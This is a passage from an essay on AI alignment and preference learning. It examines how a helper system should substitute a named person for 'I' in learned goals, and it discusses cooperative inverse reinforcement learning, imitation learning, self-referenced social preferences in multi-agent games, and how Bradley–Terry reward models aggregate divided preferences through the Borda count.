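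Defenders have replies to each of these. Hammerton points out that if a parent in a flood rescued two strangers' children and let her own drown, we might well say that her own child's death was worse from her position, and we would mean this as a moral judgement, not a claim about her interests. So ordinary speech may already contain a notion of this kind. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore gives up talk of goodness in *Commonsense Consequentialism* and keeps only a ranking for each agent. That avoids having to say what "better relative to Abe" means, but it also gives up the plain idea that people should do what is best.

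Most of these problems arise for theories of what is morally good, and they are much less serious for someone who only wants to record what people want. Alice does not claim that the world is better when she has the coffee, so nobody needs a sense of "good" in which she and Bob are both right. A family of rankings, one for each person i, describes what they want without contradiction. Regan's question still applies, though. Alice never has to choose whose ranking to act on when she reaches for the cup, but a machine that has learned u(w, i) has no goal until something settles who i is.

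### Putting Alice's name where "I" was

A helper that serves Alice should set i to Alice. Her want, u(w, i) = 1 if i has coffee, then becomes u(w, Alice) = 1 if Alice has coffee, which depends only on the world w. Her mother, Bob and the kitchen assistant could all adopt this function and would then aim for the same outcome.

The helper's goal is therefore agent-neutral by Parfit's test, because it never mentions the helper. "Neutral" here means only that the goal stays the same whoever has it, so a goal that ignores everyone except Alice can be neutral without being fair to everyone it affects. Replacing "I" with "Alice" in her sentence loses nothing, because both refer to the same person, but it would be a mistake to remove the reference to her altogether.

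The helper still needs some thoughts about itself in order to act, as the hiker chased by the bear did. If two kitchen robots share the goal that Alice has coffee, the robot by the pot has to register that it is the one by the pot.

A developer might try to get the same result with less work by using the goal "my user has coffee". Alice's assistant would behave just as before. But if Carol, a neighbour, has an assistant with the same goal, Alice's assistant aims at coffee for Alice and Carol's aims at coffee for Carol, so the goal is agent-relative.

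| Goal | Who takes the place of i | Do Alice's and Carol's assistants share an aim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice has coffee" | Alice | Yes |
| "My user has coffee" | The user of whichever assistant has the goal | No |
| "I have coffee" | The assistant itself | No |
| "Everyone has coffee" | Nobody in particular | Yes |

When the shop has one bag of beans left, two assistants with the goal "my user has coffee" will compete for it. Pettit calls this kind of conflict between agent-relative aims a "moral civil war". It can leave both sides worse off by their own standards, as Regan shows with an example of two fathers. Suppose, to add numbers to his example, that each father can give his own child a benefit of 1 or the other man's child a benefit of 2, and that they can't make a deal or influence each other's choice. Whatever the other does, each father does better for his own child by helping that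 child himself. But if both do so, each child gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if each father had helped the other's child. Assistants that cared only about their own users could end up in the same position.

This does not make "my user" a bad goal. People want their lawyers to have agent-relative aims, and Hammerton notes that common-sense morality already limits the damage by forbidding people to manipulate others into neglecting their own duties. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by everyone with a stake, rather than simply maximise anyone's preferences. A standard such as "serve your own user, but do not sabotage anyone else's assistant" would fit that proposal.

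Who "my user" refers to can also change with time. Take the goal "whoever is using the kitchen assistant now has coffee", which favours Alice at eight and Bob at noon. Anyone who adopted it at noon would want Bob to have coffee, so it is agent-neutral, but it is relative to times. Hammerton gives a rescue rule, due to John Broome, with the same structure. The rule is to spend everything on the miners who are trapped now, even if that leaves nothing for a larger number who will be trapped later.

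### Adding up wants, or adding up cups

An assistant that serves both Alice and Bob cannot take u(w, Alice) as its whole goal. It could try to be impartial by adding up how well each of them does by their own preferences. It could also aim for "coffee for everyone", which sounds impartial too. Suppose coffee is worth 3 to Alice and tea 1, while coffee is worth −4 to Bob and tea 2.

| Outcome | u(w, Alice) | u(w, Bob) | Impartial sum | People with coffee |
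|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee for both | 3 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Coffee for Alice, tea for Bob | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Tea for Alice, coffee for Bob | 1 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Tea for both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Both goals are agent-neutral, since any two assistants that adopted the same one would rank the four outcomes identically. But the sum is highest when Alice has coffee and Bob has tea, while the number of people with coffee is highest when both have it. That number is also the same for the outcomes with the highest and lowest sums, so the second goal ranks them equally.

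If Alice and Bob exchanged tastes, the sum would favour tea for Alice and coffee for Bob, but the count would not change. The sum includes a term for each person based on that person's own tastes, whereas "coffee for everyone" applies Alice's taste to everybody. A good impartial goal therefore differs from the personless reading because it still includes the persons, and a test for agent-neutrality cannot detect that difference.

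The table also shows that u(w, Alice) correctly translates what Alice wants but is an incomplete goal for a shared kitchen, because its value is 3 whether Bob gets tea or falls ill. The sum is incomplete too, because it includes each person's tastes but not the fact that Alice made the request. If one cup is left and a guest would enjoy it at 4, the sum is higher if the guest gets it, even if Alice bought the beans and asked first.

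The figures also assume that someone can measure Alice's liking for coffee on the same scale as Bob's dislike of it, but choices alone do not provide such a scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a total of the preferences people report may not track their welfare. They also point out that using a single number per outcome assumes complete preferences, meaning that a person can compare any two options. That assumption does little harm for these two drinks, but it would be much harder to defend if Alice had to weigh a career against a marriage.

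### When the loss does harm

Learning "everyone has coffee" from Alice is sometimes harmless. If Alice lives alone and nobody else will ever use the assistant, "everyone" is just Alice. If other people are affected but they all like coffee and there is plenty, everyone gets a cup and the worst result is some waste.

Dropping the person from a preference becomes a mistake when the system also serves people whose tastes differ from hers, as Bob's do. Nagel warns against generalising from one person's tastes in moral thinking, where looking for reasons that hold from everyone's point of view can "elevate personal tastes and prejudices into cosmic values". His example is people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping. He does not think they are irrational, but their reason for running gives him no reason to run.

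Dropping the person from a preference is a mistake when there isn't enough to go around, even if everyone has the same tastes. Suppose Alice and Carol both love coffee and one cup is left. Alice asks for it because she wants it for herself, but a system whose goal is "as many people as possible have coffee" has no reason to give it to her rather than to Carol.

Other wants change little when the person is dropped. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves as much for others and nobody can be kept from using it. In a city, Alice cannot have clean air unless Bob has it too, so "Alice has clean air" and "the city has clean air" are nearly equivalent while she lives there.

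Nagel imagines a man with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why the pain of the man groaning in the next bed should give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel replies that the other man's pain is just as awful. If pain gave reasons only to the person in pain, he argues, then he would have a reason to take an aspirin for his headache, but there would be no reason for him to have one. Nagel concedes that because his view seems self-evident to him, he can find little more certain to support it with. If he is right, a system that learned from Alice's statement "I want this pain to stop" that pain should stop would have learned something true, though it would still need to retain that the statement was about Alice in case there were only one painkiller.

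Some moral demands, however, change when the person is dropped. Abe wants to keep his promises. If the reference to Abe is dropped, his preference becomes "people keep their promises", and a helper with this goal would urge him to break his own if that would get Bert and Carl to keep theirs.

Even for public goods, a system may need to remember who holds a preference. Suppose Alice wants street lights outside the flat and Bob wants the street dark so that he can see the stars. The goal "the street is lit" fully states what Alice wants without naming a beneficiary, because she is not asking for any light of her own. But a system that decides for the whole street needs to know that Alice wants this and that Bob disagrees.

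### Three harder wants

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chess and Alice says, "I want to win." Let u(w, i) be 1 if i wins in w and 0 otherwise. The helper's goal is that Alice wins. Dropping Alice from the goal leaves nothing useful, because "everyone wins" is impossible and "someone wins" is true whichever player wins. The impartial sum is also 1 whichever player wins, so an assistant that served both players would have no reason to help either.

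If the assistant whispers a chess program's moves to Alice and she wins, then u(w, Alice) = 1, but she probably wanted to win by her own play. The translation was correct to substitute her name for "I", and the mistake was in defining u as 1 for any win.

Some preferences are about who does something, as when Alice says of a bookcase, "I want to do it myself." We can write this as u(w, i) = 1 if i builds the bookcase in w, and 0 otherwise. With Alice in place of i, the value is 0 if the assistant builds it, however well. The assistant may do best by passing her the screws and keeping Bob away. A machine that copied her preference with itself in place of i would try to build the bookcase itself. A system that learned "the bookcase is finished" would still treat Alice as the person who gets the bookcase, but not as the person who builds it. To avoid that error, its descriptions of worlds must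 include who did what. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about consequentialism. Utilitarians tended to count only what an act causes, but philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself.

Replacing "I" with Alice in "I want my children safe" does not settle which children the goal is about. Let u(w, i) = 1 if i's children are safe in w, and put Alice in place of i. A helper has to replace "my" before working out who "my children" are, or it could end up protecting Bob's. Even after the correct substitution, the goal could be about the particular children Alice has now, say Tom and Ann, or about whatever children she has in each world. On the second reading, the goal would cover a third child as soon as it was born, but a world in which Alice never had children would satisfy it trivially, since none of her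 children would be in danger. On the first reading, neither follows. Regan thinks it would be unacceptable if a father had to love his son essentially as "my son" and not as Tommy, and most parents would presumably say that they have both goals.

This want can also conflict with what a helper owes to others. Hammerton describes Kimbo, who has one dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it, and two other bitten children could each survive on half. A helper that fixed i as Kimbo would give the whole dose to his daughter, while the impartial sum would favour the other two if each life counts the same. Many people think Kimbo himself should save his daughter, but it does not follow that a hospital's machine should do so for him.

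### Taylor's doubt about translation

Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI alignment, considers translating such goals an unsolved problem. In her example, Alice wants good food in her stomach, but Bob does not naturally want food in Alice's stomach. To serve her, he has to convert her goal into one he can act on, which means giving her food rather than eating it himself. Taylor argues that this conversion requires understanding other minds, and that it gets harder the more a goal depends on the details of the other person's mind, as aesthetic goals do. Physicists can convert a position or a velocity from one observer's frame of reference to another's. Taylor thinks we would need something comparable for meanings, a "semantic theory of relativity", and that nobody has worked one out.

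The simple translation is enough for the food itself. Let u(w, i) measure the good food in i's stomach, and fix i as Alice. Bob then has a goal about Alice's stomach, and he can work out by ordinary planning that he should hand her the plate. Taylor would therefore be wrong to claim that nobody knows how to get from "my stomach" to "Alice's stomach".

Her argument is stronger against the substitution's assumptions. One is that the helper already has the right function u, and the chess game and the children show how easily a helper could have the wrong one. Another is that "Alice" refers to the same person in the machine's model of the world as in ours, which is less certain if the machine represents her only as an account that Bob sometimes uses. The substitution also assumes that the helper can describe worlds in terms that match hers. Taylor treats this as a separate problem, because a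 machine may categorize the world quite differently from people.

Aesthetic wants are harder still. Suppose Alice says, "I want a beautiful room." With Alice in place of i, this might become "Alice is in a room that she finds beautiful". A helper could achieve that by redecorating, or by manipulating Alice into liking the room as it is. It might instead become "Alice is in a room that is beautiful by the standards she has today", which rules out manipulation but also excludes any taste she later develops for herself. Both versions name the right person, but choosing between them requires deciding which changes in Alice's taste should count, and that is closer to the theory Taylor says is missing.

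One reader objected that a system able to model people well would already contain the information, and that developers could extract it by training on a large set of human judgements. Taylor replied that a machine may contain information about what Alice wants without pursuing it, so the difficulty is specifying the goal. Taylor also doubted that such judgements would give developers the right target, because what people say about their values can differ from what they want. The formula combines two tasks that Taylor separated, learning what Alice wants and making that the system's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could write the human into their robot's objective by hand, because their robot was a mathematical model with a term for her. Developers who train a system on examples have to get it to learn that term correctly from what Alice says and does.

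## Does a machine that learns from behaviour end up wanting the coffee itself?

A machine could learn that Alice wants coffee, even if she says nothing, by watching her in the kitchen and working out what goal would explain her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns to maximise its total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner instead starts with a record of what someone did and looks for the reward function that this person seems to be maximising.

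To do this, the learner needs a model of the kitchen, including what Alice could have done and what would have followed. It also needs an assumption about how well she chooses. Some of the methods that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues review assume that she always picks the best action. Others treat her as "noisily expert", meaning that she picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she usually does what suits her best.

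Even with these assumptions, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome had a reward of zero, anything Alice did would be optimal. A person's beliefs add more uncertainty. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

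### Paying the robot by the human's reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should not adopt a person's reward function as its own, even if it has learned the right one. People's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They call this flaw "easily fixed". The robot instead has the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, and it uses what it learns only to improve its estimate of that reward.

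Their formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game between a human H and a robot R. Only H knows θ, a parameter that describes what she wants. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. In every round they receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which can depend on the state s, both players' actions and θ. Her θ therefore determines what both players are trying to achieve, and her actions give the robot evidence about θ. The robot has no θ of its own, so it gains only when she does. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Hadfield-Menell, calls this work "assistance games".

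The game rules out a robot with a separate taste for coffee, but designers have more to do than "easily fixed" suggests. In one example from the paper, H and R make office supplies, and θ is the weight H puts on paperclips relative to staples. If a player makes p paperclips and q staples, the reward is θp + (1 − θ)q. This formula counts items without mentioning H. It works because the state of the world records only what H owns, so everything the robot makes is hers. If a colleague had a drawer too, the same formula would reward the robot for filling either drawer, so a designer would have to specify whose items count.

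Somebody also has to decide who H is. In the game she is one of the two players, but a kitchen robot needs some way to tell that Alice is H and Bob is not. If it treats whoever is in the kitchen as H, it will count Bob's refusal of coffee as evidence about Alice. *IRL in General Environments*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes an outline of the same approach that starts with one human and one machine, and lists satisfying the preferences of many humans as one of two main difficulties still to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension.

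### Four explanations for one cup of coffee

The designers must also choose which reward functions the robot will consider. Suppose it considers four and gives each a probability of 25%. They are "Alice has coffee", "whoever is acting has coffee", "someone has coffee" and "there is more coffee", which gives a reward of 1 for each cup made. Suppose also that people are ten times as likely to choose an action if its reward is one unit higher, and that the robot assumes one reward function explains the behaviour of everyone in the flat. This last assumption is strong, but researchers have used it in a version of IRL in which the learner observes several people cooperating towards a common reward.

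On the first morning Alice is alone. She can make no coffee, one cup or two cups, and she makes one and drinks it. Under the first three candidates, making no coffee is worth 0 and making one or two cups is worth 1. The three actions have weights of 1, 10 and 10, so the probability that she makes exactly one cup is 10/21, or 48%. Under "there is more coffee", the weights are 1, 10 and 100, so the probability is 10/111, or 9%.

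On the second morning Bob is at the table and there are beans for one cup. Alice can leave the beans, make the cup for herself or make it for Bob, and she makes it for herself. If the reward is for Alice having coffee, or for whoever is acting having it, the probability of that choice is 10/12, or 83%. If the reward is for someone having coffee, or for there being more coffee, a cup for Bob would earn just as much, and the probability is 10/21, or 48%.

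On the third morning Bob is at the counter, again with beans for one cup, and he makes the coffee for Alice. The probability of this is 10/12 if the shared reward is "Alice has coffee", 1/12 if it is "whoever is acting has coffee", and 10/21 for each of the other two rewards. In the last column of the table, Bob instead drinks the coffee himself that morning, despite what it does to him.

| Candidate reward | At the start | Alice, alone, makes one cup | Alice takes the last cup with Bob there | Bob gives Alice the last cup | Bob drinks it instead |
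|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has coffee | 25% | 31% | 37% | 67% | 7% |
| Whoever is acting has coffee | 25% | 31% | 37% | 7% | 67% |
| Someone has coffee | 25% | 31% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| There is more coffee | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

(Rounding makes two of the columns add up to 99%.)

Alice's stopping at one cup counts against "there is more coffee", and her keeping the last cup from Bob counts against "someone has coffee". But nothing she does on the first two mornings distinguishes between the top two rows. The robot updates by multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability of what happened under that candidate, then rescaling. While Alice is acting, "Alice" and "whoever is acting" refer to the same person in every outcome she could bring about, so both candidates give the same probability to everything she might do. The ratio of their probabilities would therefore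 be unchanged even after a thousand such mornings.

Bob breaks the tie only because the robot assumes that he and Alice share a reward function. If he left the beans alone and made himself tea, as he normally would, both candidates would give that a probability of 1/12 and the tie would remain. The robot could instead learn a separate function for each of them. That would be more accurate, but then it could not use Bob's choices to learn about Alice.

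Alice could break the tie herself by choosing now what happens when Bob will be acting. Suppose she sets the machine to brew one cup at ten, when Bob will have taken over the kitchen, and leaves a note that the cup is hers. If she wanted whoever was acting to have coffee, she would have left it for Bob.

In the cooperative game, H has a reason to go to this trouble because she benefits from what R learns. In the office supplies example, H can make only two items, while R can make 50 of each kind or 90 of one. Suppose θ is 0.49, so H slightly prefers staples, and R initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Two staples are worth 1.02 to H, and one of each item is worth 1. Suppose also that R assumes she is acting only for the immediate reward. If she makes two staples, R will infer that θ is below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, R will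 infer that she likes them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from R's.

A tie between "Alice" and "whoever is acting" becomes harmful when the robot starts to act. In the paper's version of apprenticeship, the human and the robot both act in a learning phase, and then the robot acts without her, so "whoever is acting" now refers to the robot. If it learned from the first two mornings in the table and finds beans for only one cup, the most probable reward functions give it equal reason to pour the coffee for Alice and to keep it. Only "someone has coffee" might break the tie, provided the robot does not count as someone. This can happen even though the robot is trying to maximise what it believes is the human's reward.

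Designers can prevent this by removing "whoever is acting has coffee" from the list, or by letting "whoever" cover only people, though the second fix still allows the robot to serve Bob the coffee that Alice wants. Designers who notice the problem can easily fix it by hand, but watching Alice for longer will not fix it.

### Would a machine learn to care about its own kind?

The Effective Altruism Forum essay about copying human concern for human suffering raises the same uncertainty. It assumes that a machine using IRL can easily detect this concern, and lists three attitudes the machine might learn from it: care-about(me\*, humans), care-about(me\*, X) for every X that passes some test f, and care-about(me\*, we\*). The asterisk marks a word that refers to whoever has the attitude, as "he himself" does in Castañeda's example of the editor.

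The author then asks which of these a learner should find most plausible. A fixed concern for humans would require an enormous coincidence, because for almost everything they care about, people would have had to pick their own species from "a grab bag of all the species on Earth". A test f seems more plausible, but it would also have to pick out humans for one concern after another, which is less surprising if the tests have a lot in common. "My own kind" requires no coincidence, and the author thinks evolutionary theory demands it. A learner that weighed the three would therefore prefer the third, and a machine that adopted it as its own value would care about AIs.

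The data do leave this open. Every person the machine observes is a human, so "humans" and "my own kind" refer to the same beings, just as "Alice" and "whoever is acting" refer to the same person while Alice is alone in the kitchen. Which reading the machine learns therefore depends on its prior expectations.

The argument about those expectations is less convincing because it infers what people care about from how they came to care about it. A newly hatched duckling becomes attached to the first suitable moving thing it sees, usually its mother. The same rule would have attached it to any other mother, but the duckling then follows that particular duck rather than whichever duck is nearest. Similarly, evolution could have produced creatures that care about humans without making "my own kind" part of what they want. Evolutionary theory also doesn't clearly predict concern for a whole species,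 since natural selection more directly favours care for relatives and allies. Some people give money to save whales, which is evidence that people don't care only about their own kind.

The author still thinks IRL may be the only method with a chance of working. A machine must not keep the human "we" as it stands, so something has to change the meaning of its values while preserving their effects, and the author thinks only a learning process could make the necessary adjustments.

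Replacing "we" with "humans" might not be enough, in the author's view. People justify many of their values by saying that they are good for us, and this shared justification connects the values. If a machine received the same values with fixed references to humans, it might hold each one without a reason. It would then be unable to revise them sensibly, and could become as inflexible as a fanatic. The author admits that this is not certain, because the replacement could also change the justification, so that "this is good because it is good for us" becomes "this is good because it is good for humans". The values would then stay connected, although the machine might still need a reason to care about humans.

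### A cookie for human24

One reader replied that inverse reinforcement learning does not have this problem. In the reader's example, an AI that watches human24 try to get a cookie will learn that human24 wants human24 to get it, and will learn "I get a cookie" only if someone has specifically designed it to. The reader conceded that the problem might arise for vaguer plans to have a machine learn human values and then want the same things.

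The kitchen example supports this reply. If we add "the robot has coffee" to the list of candidates, Alice provides evidence against this self-adopted reading of what she wants when she drinks the last cup instead of giving it to the robot. The robot ends up wanting coffee only if someone puts it in Alice's place when installing the inferred function, or if the function refers to "whoever is acting" instead of Alice.

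The essay's author answered that "human24 wants a cookie" is enough to act on only in a toy world with one goal. A real assistant also has to consider how healthy and tasty the cookie is and how hungry human24 is. If the assistant doesn't know why human24 wants a cookie, it cannot resolve conflicts with other goals and might keep supplying cookies regardless.

de Font-Reaulx makes a similar criticism of IRL. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she does not want the flu. A learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and then has no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but it cannot represent that she wants the one for the sake of the other. This matters for predictions about new situations. We can be confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if he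 has never met one, because we know that he wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

This is a good objection to a bare list of rewards, but it doesn't show that the machine would want a cookie for itself. Alice's reasons refer to her, just as her wants do. If she drinks coffee to stay awake for work, her helper can learn that Alice wants Alice to stay awake, and give her tea if that would also keep her awake.

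The paper gives another answer, which is harder to dismiss. For values in general, we often want an AI to act as a person would, not merely to want something for that person. For example, if a machine learns from Alice's honesty only that Alice should tell the truth, it may lie to everyone else while helping her to be honest. We want it to learn "I should tell the truth", with "I" referring to the machine.

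We want the self-adopted reading for honesty but not for coffee. The author doubts that a machine can understand human values well enough to pursue them while keeping them separate from its own. If AI did learn human values, the author says, it would treat humans as humans treat cattle. This doubt has some force against a system that stores everything it learns about values in one place, but less against a design like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues', where the robot treats Alice's wants as facts to find out and its own objective stays fixed.

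### Copying what Alice does

Imitation is a different way to learn from behaviour, and it can unintentionally make the "I" in Alice's preference refer to the machine. The machine learns a policy that does what Alice would do in the same situation, without inferring what she was trying to achieve.

Suppose a developer records Alice's mornings with a camera on her head and sensors on her hands, then trains a robot to make the same movements when it sees the same things. Her policy might be roughly "when a full cup is in front of me, bring it to my mouth". The robot will then raise cups to its own head. It need not want anything to behave as the self-adopted reading predicts, as far as its body allows. In Kaplan's terms, it has copied the rule for "I" but not the person Alice's "I" referred to.

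If the developer instead films from the ceiling and describes each movement by where it ends, the policy might become "move the full cup to Alice's mouth", and the robot would bring her the coffee. Whether the learned policy still refers to Alice therefore depends partly on how the developer records the data. A language model's earliest training also consists of imitation. The text it imitates is full of people writing "I", so some of their concern for themselves could become the model's concern for itself.

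A learner that infers the reward can also use abilities that Alice lacks. In the office example, a robot that copied H would make two items, whereas one that inferred θ could make 90 or 100.

Copying "I" is sometimes a mistake, but in some respects the machine has to do it. In an online discussion of how machines might learn preferences from people's mental models, one participant pointed out that an AI will be in a different place from the person it learns from. If it copied that person's map of the situation, it would act as if it were standing where they are. It needs to copy how the person builds a map, then build one around itself. So if Alice thinks "the pot is to my left", the robot should work out where the pot is relative to itself, but still give the coffee to Alice.

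Another participant considered the rule "If someone is drowning, I should help them" and expected it to contain two wants, one for the person to be helped and one for the speaker to get the credit for helping. An AI that learned both would first try to help its user make the rescue, and would rescue the person itself if that was impossible. An AI that only imitated the user would jump in itself, and one that learned only the first want would have no reason to let the user try first.

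### Judging others by one's own rewards

The robot in the cooperative game has no preferences of its own. A machine that has its own rewards might use them to understand people by putting itself in their place. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested this idea with simulated agents playing simple games. Each agent's "reward model" was a model of its own reward, and the agents were not chat assistants or models trained on human preferences.

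Each agent saw what the others observed and did, but not how much reward they received. From its own experience, it learned a function that predicted its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applied the same function to another agent's observations and actions, in effect estimating the reward it would have received itself in the other agent's place.

This works because every observation is centred on the agent that makes it. The function an agent learns is about "me", so when it is given another agent's observations, "me" refers to that agent. This is like translating u(w, i) into u(w, Alice), except that the function comes from the learner's tastes, not Alice's.

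The agent then used its estimates in a social preference, a part of its objective that depends on how others are doing. A benevolent version valued the others' gains. Another weighed the agent's own gains against the others'. A third, inequity aversion, penalised being behind or ahead of the others. Mohamed and colleagues either added the social preference to the agent's reward or used the estimates to change how strongly the agent learned from each action. They compared these agents with purely selfish ones and with agents that could see everyone's true rewards, training each chosen version eight times from scratch.

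In a game called Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point when it pulls a lever. If enough agents pull it at once, a door opens and every agent at the door gains 10 points. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, but the best self-referenced agents did. In groups of five, they reached the maximum total of 17 points, as did agents that saw the true rewards. An agent that had once gone through the open door could recognise what the door was worth to another agent.

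In Clean Up, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but the apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river, which earns nothing. The most productive group was five benevolent agents that saw the true rewards. Together they ate about 1,530 apples per episode, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates of the rewards ate about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the work almost equally.

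These self-referenced agents, which guessed the rewards, also outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true ones, but they also had an estimate of what each agent could expect to earn later. Without that estimate, an agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner's apples are about to grow. Mohamed and colleagues think this is why agents that saw the true rewards and had a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating altogether.

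The results were weaker in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. Benevolent agents using their own estimates doubled the selfish agents' total, but the best agents with true rewards produced even more. Nearly all of that extra production went to a single agent.

Another kind of failure occurred in Clean Up when agents could see only the area around them. The inequity-averse agents that had shared well now earned nothing unless they had a memory. Their estimates of current rewards were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. But their estimates of future earnings misled them, because these now depended on parts of the map that an agent had not learned to value from the other's position.

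All this assumes that the agents get the same rewards for the same events. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed that assumption by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. An agent that gets 1 per apple then underestimates what apples are worth to those two. Even so, the poorest member of the self-referenced groups ended up better off than the poorest member of groups that saw the true rewards (224 against 117 under inequity aversion, and 101 against 1 under benevolence).

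This is weak evidence that the substitution is harmless. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others in every group, including the groups that could see the difference. Since no group acted on the difference even when it could see it, the experiment could not show what is lost by missing it. All five agents also still liked apples. Mohamed and colleagues say that this method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events.

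Bob is such a case for anyone who loves coffee. A machine with Alice's tastes that imagined itself in Bob's place would pour him a cup. It would be trying to benefit the right person but would have his preference wrong. A robot rewarded only for keeping its battery charged would do worse, since it would judge how well off Alice was by how close she was to a socket. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its own rewards as a first guess about another agent's, then correct the guess using IRL as it watches what the other does. In the flat, the machine would start by assuming that Bob probably likes coffee too, and drop that assumption after he had refused it a few times. It can do this only if it keeps track of which refusals were Bob's.

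## What does a reward model trained on comparisons keep of the person who compared?

The data that developers usually collect for chat assistants do not identify who made each choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical record as containing a prompt x, the response y⁺ that someone preferred and the response y⁻ that they rejected.

From these records, developers fit a score r(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x. They need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on how far its score is ahead:

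P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts r to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the records, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that this is logistic regression on the differences between scores.

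Seven of the ten people who compared a reply recommending coffee with one recommending tea chose coffee. If d is the coffee reply's reward minus the tea reply's, the training loss summed over their choices is −7 log σ(d) − 3 log(1 − σ(d)). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which makes d equal to ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Training would give the same d if Alice had answered ten times and chosen coffee seven times. The Bradley–Terry model can represent divided choices only as noise, so it treats three people who firmly prefer tea like three slips by someone who likes coffee.

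The reward r depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, so training turns Alice's "I prefer this" into "this is the better answer to that prompt". The model keeps information about the person only when the prompt includes it. "Coffee makes me ill. What should I drink?" is a different prompt from "What should I drink?" alone, so r can rank tea first for it without any change of method. The model then keeps the description but not who gave it, and would rank the answers the same way for anyone else who typed that prompt.

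### Seventy per cent like peanuts

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the model's input. When developers pool comparisons from many annotators, each annotator's identity is hidden context. So are the day of the week, passing errors and the criterion the annotator applied. The paper writes utility as u(a, z), where a is an option and z is the hidden context, and derives what a model given only a will learn.

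The reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another option, given how z varies in the population. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite set of options and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the model can give any option any score, and that developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry loss, with or without a penalty on large scores.

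The proof starts with the best fit without a penalty, where each option's predicted wins against all the others add up to its actual wins. If we also count each option as tying with itself, the predicted total is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher score must have more actual wins. A penalty adds a term that also rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

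Suppose a canteen's assistant learns from people who compare three dishes. Seventy per cent rank the peanut dish first, rice second and bread third. The other thirty per cent are allergic to peanuts and rank rice first, bread second and the peanut dish third.

| Dish | Share preferring it to the peanut dish | Share preferring it to rice | Share preferring it to bread | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
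| Peanut dish | – | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Rice | 30% | – | 100% | 0.65 |
| Bread | 30% | 0% | – | 0.15 |

(The paper's formula includes each dish's tie with itself. That changes the scores to 0.63, 0.60 and 0.27, but not their order.)

The peanut dish scores highest, so an assistant that maximises the learned score recommends it to everyone who asks what to eat without mentioning an allergy. The scores do not describe either group well. Without a penalty, the best fit puts the peanut dish 0.16 ahead of rice and 1.82 ahead of bread. The model therefore predicts that 54% of people prefer peanuts to rice, but 70% do, and that 84% prefer rice to bread, but everyone does.

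The scores also don't reflect how much is at stake. The allergic people would have given the same answers if they only mildly disliked peanuts. Suppose rice is worth 2 and bread 1 to everybody, while the peanut dish is worth 3 to those who like it and −100 to those who are allergic. The average value is then 2 for rice and −27.9 for the peanut dish. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it gets. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most customers but seriously harms the few who need the money.

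The winner can also depend on which other dishes are on the menu. If the canteen adds pasta, which everyone ranks just below rice, the peanut dish still scores 0.70 but rice rises to 0.77 and comes first, though nobody's tastes have changed. The peanut lovers could then make their dish win again by falsely ranking rice last. Voting theorists have long known that voters can benefit from this kind of false ranking under the Borda count.

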